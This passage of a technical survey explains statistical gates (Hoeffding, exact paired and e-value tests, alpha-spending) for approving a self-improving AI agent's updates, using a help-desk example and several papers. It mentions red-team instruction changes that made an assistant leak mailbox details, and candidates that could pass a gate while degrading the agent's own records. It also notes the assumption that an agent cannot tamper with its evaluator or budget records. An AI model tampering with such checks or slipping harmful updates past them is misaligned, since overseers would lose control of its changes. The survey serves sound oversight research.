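for every such function, each with its own α. At the help desk, one g would be the rate of harmful errors minus 0.02, and another could be the same quantity for kettle complaints alone. The person who designs the algorithm has to make it meet these conditions, so the user doesn't have to discover by trial and error which settings happen to produce acceptable behaviour. Thomas and his coauthors demonstrated the approach on predicting students' grades without favouring men or women, and on adjusting insulin doses in a simulator.

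An algorithm can keep this promise only if it is allowed to return no solution. If the company has only 100 tickets and the candidate makes no harmful error on any of them, the exact upper limit on its error rate is still 2.95%. Even a perfect candidate would fail with so few tickets, so failure here shows only that the company has too little evidence.

When the test returns "No solution found", the incumbent stays in use, which is safe only if it meets the limit. If the strike has pushed the incumbent's rate of harmful errors above the 2% limit, the company needs another fallback, such as passing delivery tickets to staff until a candidate qualifies.

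### How many tickets a fixed test needs

Suppose the strike note raises the true solve rate from 80% to 85%. The company wants a test with a 5% error probability and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing a candidate that is this much better.

Give each ticket a score of 1 if only the candidate solved it, −1 if only the incumbent did, and 0 if they did equally well. The average score estimates the rise in the solve rate. Scores now span a range of 2 instead of 1, so Hoeffding's margin doubles to √(2 ln(1/α)/n). The candidate passes if its average is above the margin for α = 0.05. To pass 80% of the time, it also needs room for an unlucky sample, which adds a second margin with 0.2 in place of 0.05. The true rise has to cover both:

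0.05 = √(2 ln 20 / n) + √(2 ln 5 / n),

n = 2(√ln 20 + √ln 5)² / 0.05² ≈ 7,200.

At 1,000 tickets a week, the test would take more than seven weeks, and by then the strike might be over.

An exact paired test needs far fewer. It ignores the tickets on which the two versions did equally well. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, its chance of winning any of the remaining tickets is at most one half, like a coin toss. Suppose the versions differ on m tickets and the candidate wins w of them. The chance of at least that many wins is at most

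p = Σ (m choose j) / 2ᵐ, summed over j from w to m,

and the candidate passes if p is 0.05 or less.

The number of tickets needed depends on how often the two versions' results differ. If the candidate alone solves 10% of tickets and the incumbent alone solves 5%, the test reaches 80% power with about 400 tickets. If the two versions succeed and fail independently of each other, their results differ on 29% of tickets and the test needs about 740. One week's traffic is enough in both cases. With 100 wins and 50 losses for the candidate in 1,000 tickets, the exact p-value is below 1 in 10,000. On the same data, Hoeffding's margin is 7.7 points, which exceeds the observed rise of 5 points, so the candidate would fail a test based on that margin.

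Small improvements are hard to confirm with any test. If the versions still differ on 15% of tickets but the true rise is only one point, the exact test needs more than 9,000 tickets. A company that requires proof of improvement will reject many slightly better updates. It could instead require proof that the candidate is not worse by more than, say, two points, but then it has to watch for small losses adding up across updates.

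### A test the company can check at any time

During a strike, the company will want to check the results every day and adopt the note as soon as they are convincing. The exact test isn't valid when used this way, because a company that recalculated p after every ticket would eventually see it fall below 0.05 even if the candidate were no better than the incumbent.

Tests based on e-values do allow it. An e-value is a number, never negative, that the company calculates from the data and whose expected value is at most 1 if the candidate fails the requirement. One way to build it is as the money in an imaginary game. The company starts with 1 unit. Each time the versions differ on a ticket, it bets a third of its money that the candidate won. A win multiplies the money by 4/3 and a loss multiplies it by 2/3. If the candidate wins with probability p, the expected multiplier is

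p · (4/3) + (1 − p) · (2/3) = 2/3 + 2p/3,

which is at most 1 when p is at most one half. So if the candidate is no better, the company can't expect to make money on any bet, whatever has happened before.

The mathematician Jean Ville proved the result that makes this useful in 1939. Suppose the company stops as soon as its money reaches 20, or after n tickets if that never happens. Choosing when to stop can't make unprofitable bets profitable on average, so its expected money at that point is at most 1. Let q be the probability that the money reached 20. Since the money is never negative, its expected value is at least 20q. Therefore 20q ≤ 1, and q is at most 5%. The argument works for every n, so it also covers a test with no planned end. In general, if Eₜ is the money after t tickets,

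P( Eₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t ) ≤ α.

Because of Ville's inequality, the company can check the money as often as it likes and adopt the candidate the first time the money reaches 20. For example, 19 wins and 6 losses bring the money to (4/3)¹⁹ × (2/3)⁶, or about 20.8.

Being able to check the results at any time makes the test somewhat less powerful. By a rough calculation, the e-value test needs about 530 tickets for an 80% chance of passing the candidate that wins 10% of tickets and loses 5%, compared with 400 for the exact test. But the e-value test often finishes early, and uses about 370 tickets on average. Betting a third of the money is ideal only if the candidate wins two thirds of the disagreements. The company can change the size of its bets as it learns, as long as it sets each bet before seeing the result.

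The same method works for harmful errors. The test starts again with 1 unit and multiplies it by 0.25 after each harmful error and by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, after each ticket without one. If the true rate is 2% or more, the expected multiplier is at most 1. A candidate that makes no harmful errors passes after 198 tickets, compared with 149 for an exact test with a fixed sample size. Each harmful error cancels the gain from about 91 tickets without one. A candidate whose true rate is 0.5% passes after about 370 tickets on average.

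If a week's results are inconclusive, the company can continue the next week with the money it has, as long as nobody edits the candidate. If somebody does, the money goes back to 1. The test also assumes that, given everything seen so far, a candidate that fails the requirement has no advantage on the next ticket. A single outage that produces 300 nearly identical tickets breaks this assumption, because one lucky answer wins 300 bets in a row. The company should treat such a batch as one bet. In 2026, Zayx Shawn proposed PACE, an acceptance test of this kind for agents that change themselves.

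### Gains on failures and losses on successes

Many self-improving agents learn from their failures, but an update that fixes failures can break what already worked. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out how much gain on the failures is enough to make up for the damage in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*. Their theory covers agents that edit their own prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model.

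Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate. Let G be the part of the overall improvement that comes from failed tasks, which is Z times the average improvement on those tasks. Let D be the average size of the change on retained tasks, the ones the incumbent already handled well, counting gains and losses alike. (A task that the incumbent solves only sometimes counts partly as failed and partly as retained.) In the worst case, all the change on retained tasks is loss, so

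overall improvement ≥ G − (1 − Z) · D.

Suppose an agent fails on 30% of tasks and the operator permits an average change of 2 points on the rest. The possible loss is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points, so G must exceed that. Because the agent fails on only 30% of tasks, it has to improve by more than about 4.7 points on those tasks. The help desk fails on 20%, so G must exceed 1.6 points, which requires an improvement of more than 8 points on the failed tickets.

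#### The two-gate rule

The operator can't observe G, D or Z directly and has to estimate them. In the rule that Cai and colleagues propose, a candidate must have an estimated G of at least g and an estimated D of at most d. A further check makes sure that the guaranteed margin is positive after allowing for estimation error:

g − ε_G − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z)(d + ε_D) > 0.

Here Ẑ is the estimated failure rate, and each ε is the largest error the operator allows for in one estimate. If the sampling assumptions hold, the chance of adopting a candidate that improves the agent by less than this margin is at most a stated value. The guaranteed margins of successive updates add up, as long as the error probabilities of all the steps sum to no more than the budget.

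As with the help desk, the agent generates a change from one batch of failures, and the operator freezes it, then does new runs on other tasks with and without the change. After adopting each change, the operator needs new reference data, because the old records show which tasks the agent failed before the change.

The rule is very demanding in practice. Cai and colleagues illustrate it with 1,000 failed tasks, a stored sample of 2,000 tasks, 20,000 runs of each version per task and a total error probability of about 12%. With those numbers and a permitted change of 2 points, their formulas require a G of about 19.1 points for the help desk. The highest possible G is 20, so a candidate would have to fix nearly every failed ticket. The evaluation would take about 100 million runs.

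#### The ceiling

As an agent improves, it has fewer failures left to fix, and eventually the largest possible gain is smaller than the permitted loss. Even with perfect measurement, the help desk's rule could not accept any update once the agent solved about 98% of tickets. With the sample sizes in the illustration, the rule could not accept any update to an agent that solved 82%.

This ceiling comes from the rule, not the agent, and an alternative rule can accept updates above it. The alternative subtracts the losses measured for the particular candidate instead of the largest permitted change, and it doesn't count improvements on retained tasks against the candidate. Testing still takes more runs as the agent's average score approaches a perfect score. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs any reliable procedure needs grows at least in proportion to 1/u,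 where u is the gap between those two scores. In their design for the alternative rule, the number of tasks and the number of runs per task each grow roughly as 1/u², so halving the gap multiplies the total number of runs by about 16.

Like the calibrated caps, both rules limit only averages. If the permitted average change is 2 points, a candidate could fail every kettle complaint and stay within the limit. The theory also uses a single reward, so the company would still need its separate limit on harmful errors.

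#### The chance of generating a good candidate

A gate can only choose from the changes the agent proposes. If each independent attempt has probability P of producing a change that meets the target, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ. No selection method can have a higher chance of finding a qualifying change. For example, if one attempt in twenty succeeds, ten attempts produce at least one qualifying change 40% of the time. More attempts raise this chance, but the company then has to test more candidates and needs stronger evidence for each to keep the overall error rate the same.

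When an agent stops improving, this calculation can help find the reason. Cai and colleagues tried it on DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems, with 96 attempts for each of three ways of generating changes. On extra test tasks, between 26% and 38.5% of the attempts appeared to meet the target, though these shares are very uncertain. The gate, which had only 48 tasks per setting, passed two of the 288 attempts.

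One rejected update had an estimated G of 14.6 points, but its lower confidence limit was 3.8, below the required 5. Later runs supported a real improvement of at least 5.6 points on the extra tasks. So most of the stalling in this experiment probably came from too little test data, not a shortage of good ideas. The target was also loose. It required a gain of 5 points but allowed an average change of 50 points on retained tasks, so an update could meet it and still make the agent worse overall.

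#### Why one good update doesn't predict the next

Cai and colleagues also construct a case in which the first update succeeds and the probability of generating another good one then falls to zero. The agent writes its own updates, so each update may also change how well it writes the next one. In a related proof, they describe two agents that differ in their chance of producing a good update but treat users identically, so no test on customer tickets could tell them apart.

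At the help desk, a candidate might give better replies but stop recording why tickets failed. It would pass the gate, and next week's proposals would be worse because the agent would have less to learn from. The company could catch this by also checking the quality of the records, but only if someone had anticipated the problem.

### A gate without error margins

*Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a technical report from the team behind the personal health assistant Kicker, describes a gate that does not account for chance variation in test results. The gate covers only updates to the assistant's instructions. A candidate needs at least five completed test runs, a measured risk of no more than 0.1 in any category of violation, and no more risk than the current version. It must also be at least as useful as the current version, or nearly as successful at lower cost. If no version qualifies, the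 current instructions stay in use.

The gate compares the measured figures directly, and the team states that this gives no statistical guarantee. Five runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. Comparing averages directly is also unreliable with larger samples. If the help desk adopted every candidate that solved at least as many of 1,000 tickets as the incumbent, a candidate whose true solve rate was one percentage point lower would have about a one-in-five chance of being adopted.

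To test the gate, the Kicker team wrote two deliberately risky instruction changes. The milder one encouraged the assistant to accept reasonable offers on the owner's behalf, and the stronger one told it to share requested details from the mailbox and stop asking questions. Across three language models, the gate rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt these changes or repaired versions of them, twelve for risk and eight for lost usefulness. On Qwen3-14B, adopting the changes directly would have raised violations from 21 in 140 simulated attacks to 39 for the milder change and 55 for the stronger one, and the gate prevented both increases.

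Those are useful catches, but the experiment gives little evidence about how often the gate would reject a good update, because none of the updates it tested were meant to be good. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the risky changes caused at most one violation, so there was little to catch. The gate accepted only one attempt, the milder change on GPT-5.6 Luna.

None of 20 repairs that added a standard clause to the instructions passed the checks. A repair written by a language model did better, cutting violations on GPT-5.6 Luna from 9 in 84 attack runs to none and raising the number of tasks completed safely from 78 to 87 out of 87. A broad rule the team wrote by hand did equally well. If the 84 runs without violations were independent, the 95% upper limit on the true violation rate would be 3.5%. But they were 28 attacks repeated three times, and if each attack always had the same outcome, the limit would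 be about 10%. The team also knew these families of attack while developing the benchmark, so they weren't confirmation data in the strict sense.

The team found the most serious problems in checks separate from the gate. They deleted an itinerary from the assistant's memory and confirmed that it was gone, but after 11 idle minutes an entry had reappeared, because the assistant could still learn it again from the original conversation. They also found that a request to write a draft using read-only permission reached the simulated email provider, which refused it. The assistant's own software should have blocked the request first. The gate could not have found either fault, because it compares versions of the instructions and both faults lie in the surrounding software. The help desk's gate would also miss such faults if its test copy replaced the real memory and payment systems with simplified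 ones.

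## Controlling error over a long series of updates

A gate can evaluate each candidate well and still let the agent get worse over a year of weekly updates. This can happen in two ways.

Suppose the agent proposes one update a week for twenty weeks, and each candidate solves exactly as many tickets as the incumbent. If the company tests each one on fresh tickets with a 5% error probability, the chance of at least one false acceptance is about 64%, the same as for an agent that tries twenty times and deletes its failed attempts.

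The other kind of harm can occur without any errors. Suppose the company requires only that a candidate's solve rate be no more than one percentage point below the incumbent's. If each of twenty adopted candidates is one point worse than the version it replaces, the solve rate falls from 80% to 60%, even though every adoption met the requirement. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. It can occur when drug trials test only whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, and each approved drug becomes the standard for the next trial.

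### Bio-creep in medical software

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates both problems for diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. The software classifies patients as sick or healthy. Its sensitivity is the share of sick patients it classifies correctly, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it classifies correctly. An update counts as acceptable if neither figure falls by more than 5 percentage points and at least one rises.

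They compared six policies. Blind approves every update and Fixed approves none. Reset tests each candidate against the latest approved version, and Baseline tests it against the original version, both with a 5% error probability. BAC ("bad approval count") requires a candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. It limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps, so the chance of one or more in that window is at most 20%. BABR is less strict than BAC and limits a ratio instead of a count.

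The gate can compare a candidate with every earlier version without splitting the error probability α among the comparisons. It starts with the oldest version and stops at the first failure, so a candidate must pass every comparison to be approved. If the candidate is really unacceptable compared with some of the versions, it can be approved only if it passes the comparison with the oldest of those by luck, and the chance of that is at most α. This method takes more computing time, because the company has to keep running its old versions on new data.

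The table shows specificity, and the results for sensitivity were nearly the same.

| Policy | Slow deterioration, final version | Alternating quality, final version | Rapid improvement, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.7% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Blind | omitted | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| Reset | 71.9% | 80.1% | 77.0% |
| Baseline | 77.8% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| BAC | 78.1% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 78.2% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

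In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the approved version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Each proposal was acceptable on its own, but approving two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Reset approved about nine proposals over 200 steps and lost about 7 points on both measures. Feng and colleagues left Blind out because it always ended with a useless classifier.

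Baseline did well there but badly in the second simulation, where proposals improved for 15 steps and then switched between worsening and improving every ten steps. Because Baseline compared every candidate with the original weak version, it let the software lose most of its gains and made up to 6.3 bad approvals per window on average. A fixed reference prevents gradual decline below the starting point, but it doesn't protect later improvements.

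In the third simulation, every proposal was 4 points better than the approved version on both measures. BAC eventually reached the same level as the others but approved improvements later, so patients had worse software in the meantime. The paper's text mentions a 4% gap between the final versions under BABR and Reset, but its results table lists both at about 80.2%.

These are simulations with 50 runs each, too few to measure rare errors precisely. They also assume mostly stable conditions. In a further test, the proposals were worse than the approved version on average but better at certain times. BAC ended with a specificity of 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for never updating. A help desk could make the same mistake by adopting a note that works only during a strike.

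In the journal version of the study, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) recommend checking that the ranking of versions stays fairly stable, for example by tracking a moving average of the scores of all past proposals. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) drops the assumption of constant conditions and lets the software abstain from a prediction, counting each abstention as a known loss. The average loss then stays below the loss for abstaining plus a chosen margin, as long as conditions change by no more than a stated amount between steps.

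### Dividing an error budget

The company can prevent the accumulation of chance errors by giving each test a share of one error budget. Let H_k be the event that candidate k fails the requirement, and A_k the event that the gate adopts it. A false acceptance at test k means that both happen. Before the test, the company fixes a share α_k and uses a test that adopts a failing candidate with probability at most α_k, whatever has happened so far. Then

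P(H_k and A_k) ≤ α_k.

The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which statisticians call the union bound. Therefore

P(any false acceptance) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ,

as long as the company chooses shares that add up to no more than δ. The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent of one another. This is useful because next week's candidate depends on which candidate passed this week. The bound also wastes little when the shares are small. Twenty independent tests at 0.25% each have a combined error probability of 4.9%, and the union bound gives 5%.

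*Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) credits this method, alpha-spending, to 2008 work by Dean Foster and Robert Stine. Alpha-spending controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false acceptance.

If the company knows how many tests it will run, it can divide the budget equally. The help desk's permission allows ten updates with a 5% chance of any false acceptance, so each test gets 0.5%. To pass, a candidate may then make at most 9 harmful errors in 1,000 tickets, instead of the 12 allowed in a single test at 5%. A candidate as safe as the incumbent would still pass this part of the test about 97% of the time.

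If the series has no planned end, equal shares eventually add up to more than any budget, so the shares have to shrink. One schedule gives update k the share α_k = δ/(k(k+1)). Since 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the terms cancel in pairs and the first K shares add up to δ(1 − 1/(K+1)), which never reaches δ.

The table gives the number of tickets needed for an 80% chance of accepting a candidate that raises the solve rate from 80% to 85%, with δ = 5%. The figures for Hoeffding's inequality use the sample-size formula given earlier. Those for the exact paired test use a normal approximation and assume that 10% of tickets are solved only by the candidate and 5% only by the incumbent. The last column gives the largest number of harmful errors in 1,000 tickets that still supports a harmful-error rate below 2%.

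| Test | Share of the budget | Tickets, Hoeffding | Tickets, exact paired test | Harmful errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 8,100 | about 500 | 11 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 13,100 | about 1,050 | 6 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 18,200 | about 1,700 | 3 |

The share falls by a factor of about 5,000 between the first test and the hundredth, but the sample size required by Hoeffding's inequality only slightly more than doubles, because it grows with the logarithm of 1/α_k. The help desk gets only 1,000 tickets a week, though, so a candidate with the incumbent's 0.5% rate of harmful errors passes the harm test about 99% of the time at the first test, 76% at the tenth and 26% at the hundredth. Statisticians call this loss of power "alpha-death".

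*An exhaustive ADDIS principle for online FWER control* (2023) describes procedures that use up the error budget more slowly by returning a candidate's share when the gate accepts that candidate. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false acceptance, within its bound because a correct acceptance adds no error, and once a false acceptance has occurred, later errors don't change the rate. In simulations, these procedures still had little power.

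Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, went further with a method called ADDIS-Spending. It also returns a test's share of the error budget when the result is very weak or fairly promising, so only results in between use up the budget. It usually accepts more good candidates than plain alpha-spending, but its guarantee needs extra assumptions, such as independent tests. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) points out that tests in drug trials with a shared control group aren't independent. A help desk's tests wouldn't be independent either if it compared several weeks' candidates with the same recorded results from the incumbent.

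The company can also start again with a new budget. Each new permission at the help desk would come with another 5% error budget, so four permissions a year would allow up to a 20% chance of at least one false acceptance. BAC does something similar by returning each test's share to the budget once the test leaves its 15-step window. This keeps the gate useful, but the limit then applies to each window and not to the life of the agent. Feng and colleagues conclude that none of their automatic policies can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

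### Controlling the proportion of bad updates

A company that expects to adopt many updates might tolerate a few bad ones. The false discovery rate is the expected proportion of accepted updates that are bad. If a gate with a 10% false discovery rate adopts 40 updates, about four are probably bad. A procedure that controls only this rate may be almost certain to accept at least one bad update over a long series.

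BABR uses a version of this idea. It labels an approved version as a new benchmark when tests show that it is better than the previous benchmark. At each step, it requires

(error shares spent in the window) / (1 + new benchmarks in the window) ≤ 0.2.

With two new benchmarks, the gate can spend shares totalling 0.6 instead of 0.2. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks instead of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions, each acceptable compared with the other. The extra freedom made little difference in their simulations, where average specificity was 75.7% under BABR and 75.3% under BAC even when proposals improved quickly.

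Controlling the proportion of false acceptances suits updates whose mistakes are small and easy to reverse, such as changes to the wording of replies. Feng and colleagues recommend it when the aim is to improve on average and occasional drops are tolerable. Family-wise control is better suited to cases where one bad update could do serious harm, because a limit on the proportion doesn't account for how bad each false acceptance is. One of the four bad updates out of 40 could be the one that gives out customers' addresses. The help desk could first test every candidate for harmful errors under a family-wise budget. It could then use new tickets to test the solve rates of those that pass, under a limit on false discoveries.

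Neither method stops bio-creep if the requirement allows small losses. The company also has to choose the right version to compare against, or require every update to be an improvement.

### From the Gödel machine to statistical evidence

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a self-improving program that uses proofs instead of tests. It changes its own code only after formally proving that the change is more useful than keeping the current code and searching for other proofs. The proofs can involve probabilities, so uncertainty doesn't rule out the approach. But it isn't practical for complex learning systems, because we lack mathematical models of them and their environments that are good enough to prove anything useful.

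Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical certificate. They first published the method in October 2025 and revised it substantially in 2026. The revised protocol handles each candidate much like the help desk's single adoption decision, with free screening, a frozen candidate and paired results on fresh tickets. It adds three rules for a series of tests:

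1. Before seeing any result, the company gives the test the next number, k, and records the share α_k as spent.
2. It adopts the candidate only if the test passes and the version going live is exactly the one it tested.
3. It records the outcome, even if the test failed or a crash interrupted it, and continues from whichever version is now in use.

Recording the share first prevents the company from restarting after a bad result and treating the next attempt as test number one again.

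The theorem applies the union bound to the whole series of updates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gate never accepts a candidate that doesn't improve the true score. In that case, the true score of the version in use never falls, which also rules out bio-creep. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the gate will ever accept a candidate.

The guarantee requires each test to be valid given everything that happened before it. It also assumes that the score and the mix of tickets stay the same, and that the agent can't alter the evaluator, the data or the budget records. If the tickets change, the company needs a new argument for why its sample is still representative. Wu and colleagues note that dividing time into periods, each with its own budget, doesn't remove this need. A certificate also covers only what the company tested, so showing that one retrained model is better is weak evidence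 that the same training procedure will produce another good model next month.

### What the Statistical Gödel Machine experiments found

Wu and colleagues tested the protocol on a numerical task whose answers they could all calculate in advance. A program estimated 36 integrals using one of seven levels of detail, and its score was the share of estimates within an error limit. They simulated 2,000 series of 40 proposals for each of two error limits. One policy adopted any change that looked better on eight paired results. A second added a full test at 5% each time. The Statistical Gödel Machine used the same test with the shrinking shares δ/(k(k+1)) and a total budget of 5%. The last policy rejected every proposal. "False" in the table is the share of series with at least one false acceptance.

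| Policy | False, loose limit | Final score | Paired results used | False, strict limit | Final score | Paired results used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 | 0% | 60.96% | 320 |
| 5% for each test | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 | 0% | 60.96% | 859 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 | 0% | 60.96% | 1,021 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 | 0% | 33.33% | 0 |

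Under the loose limit, testing on fresh data clearly helped, but sharing an error budget across tests did not. Testing each candidate at 5% also produced no false acceptances, and it used slightly less data and reached a slightly higher final score. Under the strict limit, even screening was enough. The Statistical Gödel Machine made exactly the same decisions as ordinary alpha-spending, as expected, because Wu and colleagues built it from that method and do not claim any new statistics.

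They then simulated updates with random effects. Each series had 40 proposals, and 30% had no effect. The others were harmful (−0.10), slightly useful (+0.05) or strongly useful (+0.25 or +0.10, depending on the setting). In half of the settings, past success made strong proposals more likely. Each cell gives the result for testing every candidate at 5%, then for the Statistical Gödel Machine.

| Strong gain | Success breeds success | Series with a false acceptance | Useful updates adopted | Final utility | Paired results used |
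|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | No | 3.95%, 0.15% | 5.36, 5.03 | 1.30, 1.25 | 5,960, 7,135 |
| 0.25 | Yes | 3.35%, 0.20% | 7.54, 7.09 | 1.85, 1.77 | 5,969, 7,689 |
| 0.10 | No | 3.95%, 0.15% | 1.30, 0.32 | 0.12, 0.03 | 6,524, 6,737 |
| 0.10 | Yes | 3.90%, 0.15% | 1.35, 0.32 | 0.13, 0.03 | 6,554, 6,750 |

The Statistical Gödel Machine made far fewer false acceptances than testing each candidate at 5%, but it used more data and ended with lower utility in every setting. When the strong gain was 0.10, it kept only about a quarter of the utility. Its shared error budget made it miss real improvements on this workload, and nearly all the false acceptances it avoided were updates with no effect. Testing each candidate at 5% accepted a harmful update in at most one series out of 2,000.

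Forty tests at 5% could in theory produce at least one false acceptance 87% of the time. The observed rate was 4%, partly because about 12 of the 40 proposals had no effect, and only about four of those would have passed the initial screening. The test also seems to have been stricter than 5%, since it bet a fixed fraction and checked the results only three times. A help desk would come much closer to the theoretical rate if its agent produced twenty plausible but worthless candidates and each test had a full 5% chance of a false acceptance.

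Wu and colleagues also calculated how much less often their test accepts an improvement when its share is smaller. For a gain of 0.10 and at most 512 observations, the test accepts the update 28.7% of the time at a 5% share, but only 4.6% at the tenth test's share. No test could exceed 14.6% at that share with the same data, so a better test would recover only part of the loss.

#### The ImageNet-100 run

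In the most realistic experiment, Wu and colleagues updated an actual neural network. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, and then tried twice to improve it. For each attempt, they trained three copies of the current network for 20 more passes through the data at different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. They picked the copy that scored best on development images and tested it on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of 49,968 images. The first attempt's share of the allowed error probability was 2.5%, and the second's was 0.83%.

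In the first attempt, the candidate was 11.9 points more accurate than the incumbent on the test images. The candidate alone was right on 3,941 draws and the incumbent alone on 954, so the gate adopted the candidate. The second candidate, trained from the new incumbent, was 0.43 points more accurate than that incumbent on the development images but 0.02 points less accurate in the test. It alone was right on 401 draws and the incumbent alone on 405, so the gate rejected it. On a final set of images not used in any decision, the original network's accuracy was 65.4% and the adopted network's was 77.4%. The rejected network was 0.04 points more accurate than the adopted one. Training took about four hours, and each test took about half a minute.

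The run shows that the procedure can work on a real network. But a single series of two attempts can't measure an error rate, and the incumbent was easy to beat because its learning rate was too high for that stage of training. A plain 5% test would have made the same two decisions. Wu and colleagues also rechecked older experiments on image classification and a simulated spacecraft landing, and no longer count those adoptions as certified because the evidence they had kept didn't support certification.

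The test drew images at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool. This gives a valid test of accuracy on that pool as long as each attempt makes new random draws after the candidate is fixed, but it doesn't show how the network would do on new photographs. The FDA describes a research project that would also approve modifications by reusing one central benchmark dataset. A help desk could redraw tickets from an archive in the same way, but the certificate would apply to the archive and not to next month's customers.

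#### Why acceptances eventually stop

Another theorem in the paper covers a series that goes on forever. Suppose the shares α_k add up to at most δ, and the evidence from one test can favour a good candidate over a worthless one by at most a factor of C. Then the probability of accepting a good candidate at test k is at most C·α_k, and the expected number of acceptances over the agent's whole life is at most C·δ. Because this number is finite, the gate eventually stops accepting updates, however good they are.

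In their simulation, C could be as large as 2⁵¹², so the theorem doesn't predict when this would happen. At the help desk, with 1,000 tickets per test, even a candidate with no harmful errors couldn't pass after about 5,450 tests, which is more than a century of weekly updates. The falling pass rates in the schedule table would become a problem much sooner. The company can avoid the theorem's conclusion by collecting more evidence for later tests.

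### A gate that accepts nothing

Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, argue that an evaluation of a gate should report how many useful updates it blocked and how much data it used, as well as its false acceptances. A gate that rejects every update never makes a false acceptance, so it would look like the safest gate if those were the only errors counted.

In one example, a robot learns new tasks one at a time. Each update must improve success on the new task by at least 5 points and lower it on each protected old task by no more than 5 points. If the gate uses Hoeffding's inequality and makes three comparisons, it needs 4,229 paired trials per comparison to confirm that an update stays within the limit on old tasks, even when the update leaves those tasks unchanged. Running both versions on all three comparisons takes 25,374 trials, which exceeds the largest allowed budget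 of 20,000, so the gate can never accept such an update.

A better test counts the paired trials where only the new version succeeds and those where only the old one does, and puts an exact confidence bound on the rate of each. If the two versions never disagree, 117 pairs are enough. The number needed grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks, because if the old version alone succeeds in 5% of pairs, the chance of seeing no such pair in n trials is 0.95ⁿ.

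#### How the gates performed

Ma and Wu tried both gates in a simple simulator where a program had to push an object the right distance. The program started with two tasks and received eight more, one at a time, in each of 32 runs. This gave 256 opportunities to update, each with four candidates, and every gate first judged the same series of candidates. The exact gate accepted no updates with 200 trials per decision, 81 with 2,000 and 229 with 20,000. The Hoeffding gate accepted none at any of these trial counts. Another standard test, the empirical Bernstein bound, which accounts for how much the results vary, accepted none with 200 or 2,000 trials and 195 with 20,000. None of these gates accepted an update that broke the rules.

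The researchers then let each gate's decisions affect the next candidates, with a budget of 2,000 trials per decision.

| Rule | Updates adopted | Adopted updates that broke the requirement | Missed opportunities | Final success | Loss on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | none adopted | 100% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Train on the new task only | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 28.1% | 79.9 points |
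| Train on new and old tasks | 100% | 5.9% | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
| Trust a simplified model of the simulator | 87.1% | 2.7% | 10.0% | 98.4% | 0.5 points |
| Hoeffding gate | 0% | none adopted | 100% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Empirical Bernstein gate | 0% | none adopted | 100% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Exact paired gate | 37.1% | 0% | 60.4% | 59.6% | 0 points |
| Exact paired gate without the simplified model | 37.5% | 0% | 58.4% | 59.8% | 0 points |

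The best result came from a program with no gate, which kept training on examples of its old tasks. It forgot nothing, and its violation rate of 5.9% came entirely from updates that didn't improve the new task enough. The simulator probably favours this method, because the tasks are easy and the program can store every example it has seen. One of the four candidates was also designed to leave old tasks untouched, which suits the exact gate. Ma and Wu acknowledge both points and don't claim the results carry over to real robots. The comparison shows how much learning a valid gate can prevent, but it isn't evidence that a help desk can do without one.

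#### Measuring lost opportunities

The measure in the fourth column looks at rounds instead of candidates. A round counts as an opportunity if at least one of its candidates truly meets the requirement. It counts as missed if the gate adopts none of the candidates that do. The missed-opportunity rate is

(missed rounds) / (rounds with at least one acceptable candidate).

Counting individual candidates would be misleading because the gate can adopt only one per round. If four candidates in a round are all acceptable, adopting one would still count as missing 75% of them.

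Ma and Wu could calculate the rate exactly because they checked every candidate on a fixed set of 4,096 starting positions per task. This audit used over a million trial outcomes per run, compared with about 16,000 for the gate. The company can't check every possible ticket, so it would have to estimate the rate. It could retest a random sample of rejected candidates on a much larger set of tickets and record the unclear cases as unresolved.

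Dividing the permitted error probability among several updates makes each real improvement harder to detect. Suppose a candidate for the help desk truly raises the solve rate by 2 points because it alone solves 8.5% of tickets and the incumbent alone solves 6.5%. With 1,000 tickets and a 5% error probability, the exact paired test accepts the candidate about half the time. If the 5% is divided equally among ten updates, each test gets 0.5% and accepts the candidate only about one time in six. The company could accept this lower chance of approving a real improvement, use more tickets for each test, or propose fewer and larger updates.

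#### Which version to compare against

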